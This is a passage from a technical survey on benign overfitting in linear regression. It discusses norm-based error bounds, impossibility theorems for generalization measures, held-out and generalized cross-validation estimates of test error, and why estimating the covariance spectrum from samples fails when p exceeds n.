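where γ is at most of order (log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4) and B is at least ‖θ*‖. A refined version replaces tr(Σ) by the tail sum S_k, at the cost of a larger γ. Together with an upper bound on the length of the interpolator, the refined version proves that overfitting is benign under essentially the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues.

The proof uses the same Gaussian comparison as the ℓ1 result of Wang and colleagues. Here it shows that the test error of an exact fit is at most about ⟨w, h⟩²/n, where w is the error vector after rescaling by Σ^(1/2) and h is a standard Gaussian vector. The largest possible value of this expression depends mostly on B and tr(Σ).

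Koehler and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem, which rules out only bounds that use neither the training error nor the noise level. The training error matters because it is zero for Gaussian inputs but 0.28σ² for the 2n-point distribution, as the table above shows. The 2n-point sample has no exact fit, so a bound on exact fits gives no guarantee for it. The new bound also concerns the test error, which includes σ², while Bartlett and Long consider the excess risk.

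An analyst with Gaussian data could estimate tr(Σ) by the average squared length of the inputs and compute ‖θ̂‖²·tr(Σ)/n. For equal variances with p = 2n and σ = ‖θ*‖ = 1, this is about 3, while the test error is 2.5. For the spectrum with five eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001, with n = 100, it is 1.58, compared with 1.06 from the risk formula. Counting only the tail variance lowers the result to 1.05 but requires knowing how much of the variance lies in the five large directions. The proof also does not cover a sample this small. Its constant may be as large as 66, in which case splitting off five directions requires more than 21,000 examples.

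A small value of the bound shows that interpolation has worked, but a large value does not show that it has failed. For example, when λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ and n = 100, the squared length of the interpolator is so large that ‖θ̂‖²·tr(Σ)/n exceeds 10²⁵σ², while the risk formula gives an excess risk of about 68σ².

### Using the training set as well as the fitted model

If a bound can also depend on the training set, repeated inputs no longer cause trouble, but other obstacles remain. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies classification without label noise. Suppose d inputs are labelled by coin flips and at most half of the labels are revealed. One algorithm returns a random labelling that agrees with the revealed labels. It is wrong on about half of the hidden inputs, so its error over all d inputs is at least about 1/4. Another algorithm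 has a built-in guess that happens to be the true labelling, so it makes no errors.

The training set and the fitted labelling look the same in both cases. For any estimate of the error computed from these two, there is therefore some algorithm and distribution for which the estimate is wrong by about 1/8 or more, with probability close to 1/2.

Knowing which algorithm produced the model helps, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that a trade-off remains. When there are too few data to learn every possible rule, an algorithm that learns some rules well has an error that cannot be estimated reliably for all rules. In an example with 11 possible labels, every estimator of the error is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4 for some rule. They conclude that a tight bound needs explicit assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm.

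These results concern finite classification problems rather than regression with squared error, so they do not directly strengthen Bartlett and Long's theorem. That theorem covers every bound that uses only h, n and δ, so Gastpar and colleagues describe it too narrowly when they say it is limited to uniform convergence.

### Held-out data

Labelled examples held out of the fit give an unbiased estimate of the test error, and none of the impossibility results applies to this estimate. Gastpar and colleagues accept this but consider that the estimate does not explain why a method works. It is still enough for an analyst who wants to know whether a particular interpolator has failed.

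If the prediction errors are Gaussian, the test error on m held-out examples has a relative standard error of √(2/m). With 200 examples this is 10 per cent, which is small enough to detect an excess risk of σ². Detecting an excess risk of 0.05σ² at two standard errors takes about 3,200 examples. We also need to know σ², because a test error of 2 could mean σ² = 2 and no excess risk, or σ² = 1 and an excess risk of 1. Without an estimate of σ², the practical test is to compare the interpolator with tuned ridge regression on the same held-out examples. This shows whether exact fitting increases the error, but not whether both methods miss most of the signal.

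Holding out data also reduces the sample size, which can change whether an interpolator generalises. In Nakkiran's example with p = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the interpolator has excess risk 1.00 at n = 990. Ten-fold cross-validation would fit it to 891 examples at a time, where the excess risk is only 0.19. The estimate would be accurate for 891 examples but would understate the excess risk at 990 by a factor of about five.

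### Estimating the risk without held-out data

Leaving out a single example at a time nearly removes this problem. For the minimum-norm interpolator, this does not even require refitting. Let A = XXᵀ. If we fit the interpolator to all examples except the j-th, its error on the j-th label is

(A⁻¹y)_j / (A⁻¹)_jj,

by the standard formula for the inverse of a matrix in blocks. Generalised cross-validation replaces each diagonal entry of A⁻¹ by their average, tr(A⁻¹)/n. The mean squared error becomes

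GCV = n·yᵀA⁻²y / (tr A⁻¹)².

The generalized cross-validation estimate is nonzero even though every training residual is zero. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, proves that it converges to the true test error when p/n tends to a constant other than 1. The theorem holds simultaneously for the minimum-norm interpolator and for positive and slightly negative ridge penalties. It extends a result of Patil and colleagues to labels that are only approximately linear in the inputs, provided that the non-linear part vanishes as n grows. It also assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ lie between two positive constants and that the inputs are Σ^(1/2)z, where the components of z have slightly more than four moments.

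Under these assumptions, how badly interpolation fails can be estimated from the data. However, when p is proportional to n and the labels are noisy, every exact fit has excess risk bounded away from zero, so the theorem covers no cases of benign overfitting. It also excludes eigenvalues that decay towards zero, including power laws and those of most kernels.

Other results from 2026 leave the same gap. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) shows that GCV tracks the test error of ridge regression to within order 1/√n, but only for penalties bounded away from zero, which excludes exact interpolation. For kernels, *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) recommends GCV because it avoids estimating Σ, and compares it with the theoretical risk on a synthetic data set. The paper states as an expectation, without proof, that GCV matches the test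 error in this setting.

### Estimating the spectrum

The alternative is to estimate the spectrum and apply the conditions for failure directly. Imanov and colleagues compute the noise fraction v to high precision by solving the equation for κ numerically, but they start from the exact spectrum. In their experiment with digit images, they knew the exact spectrum because they treated the 1,797 images as the whole population.

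Replacing Σ by the sample covariance XᵀX/n gives an estimate of v = 1, which indicates catastrophic overfitting, for every data set with p > n. The sample covariance has only n non-zero eigenvalues, so the fractions λ_i/(λ_i + κ) can add up to n only if κ = 0, which makes each of those n fractions 1. The effective ranks cannot be estimated this way either, because the estimate of R_k is at most n, while benign overfitting requires R_{k*} to be much larger than n. Bartlett and Long mention this as an early clue to their theorem. When overfitting is benign, all but a few of the sample eigenvalues are within a constant factor of one another, whatever the shape of the true tail.

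*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a guarantee for a related quantity, the effective dimension d(α) = ∑_i λ_i/(λ_i + α) at a fixed α > 0. If (XᵀX/n + αI)⁻¹ approximates (Σ + αI)⁻¹ to within a relative error η, the estimate d̂ from the sample covariance differs from d(α) by at most η(p − d̂). This bound is additive because a sample can miss some directions entirely, and then no multiple of d̂ is a safe bound on d(α). For p = 10,005 and n = 100, d̂ is at most 100 and the error bound exceeds 9,900η, so η must be about 0.001 to guarantee an estimate accurate to within 10.

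A different calculation avoids the eigenvalues of Σ altogether. For labels that are pure noise, where the test error is σ²/(1 − v), the average of GCV over the noise is σ²·n·tr(A⁻²)/(tr A⁻¹)². Where GCV is accurate, we can therefore estimate the overfitting coefficient from the inputs alone:

1/(1 − v) ≈ n·tr(A⁻²)/(tr A⁻¹)².

The right-hand side is never below 1 and equals 1 only if all the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are equal. It becomes large when a few of them are much smaller than the rest, which is how an interpolator amplifies noise. For the spectrum with 10,000 small eigenvalues, about 95 eigenvalues of XXᵀ lie near 10 and five near 110, so the right-hand side is about 1.05, which agrees with v ≈ 0.050.

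The estimate depends on the same assumptions as GCV and, like the risk formula, can fail when features are dependent. It can also fail after routine data cleaning. If the examples come from the 2n-point distribution and the analyst first merges duplicate inputs, the estimate is close to 1 even though the excess risk is 0.42σ². If the analyst keeps the duplicates, XXᵀ is singular, and the analyst can see that new examples will often repeat old inputs.
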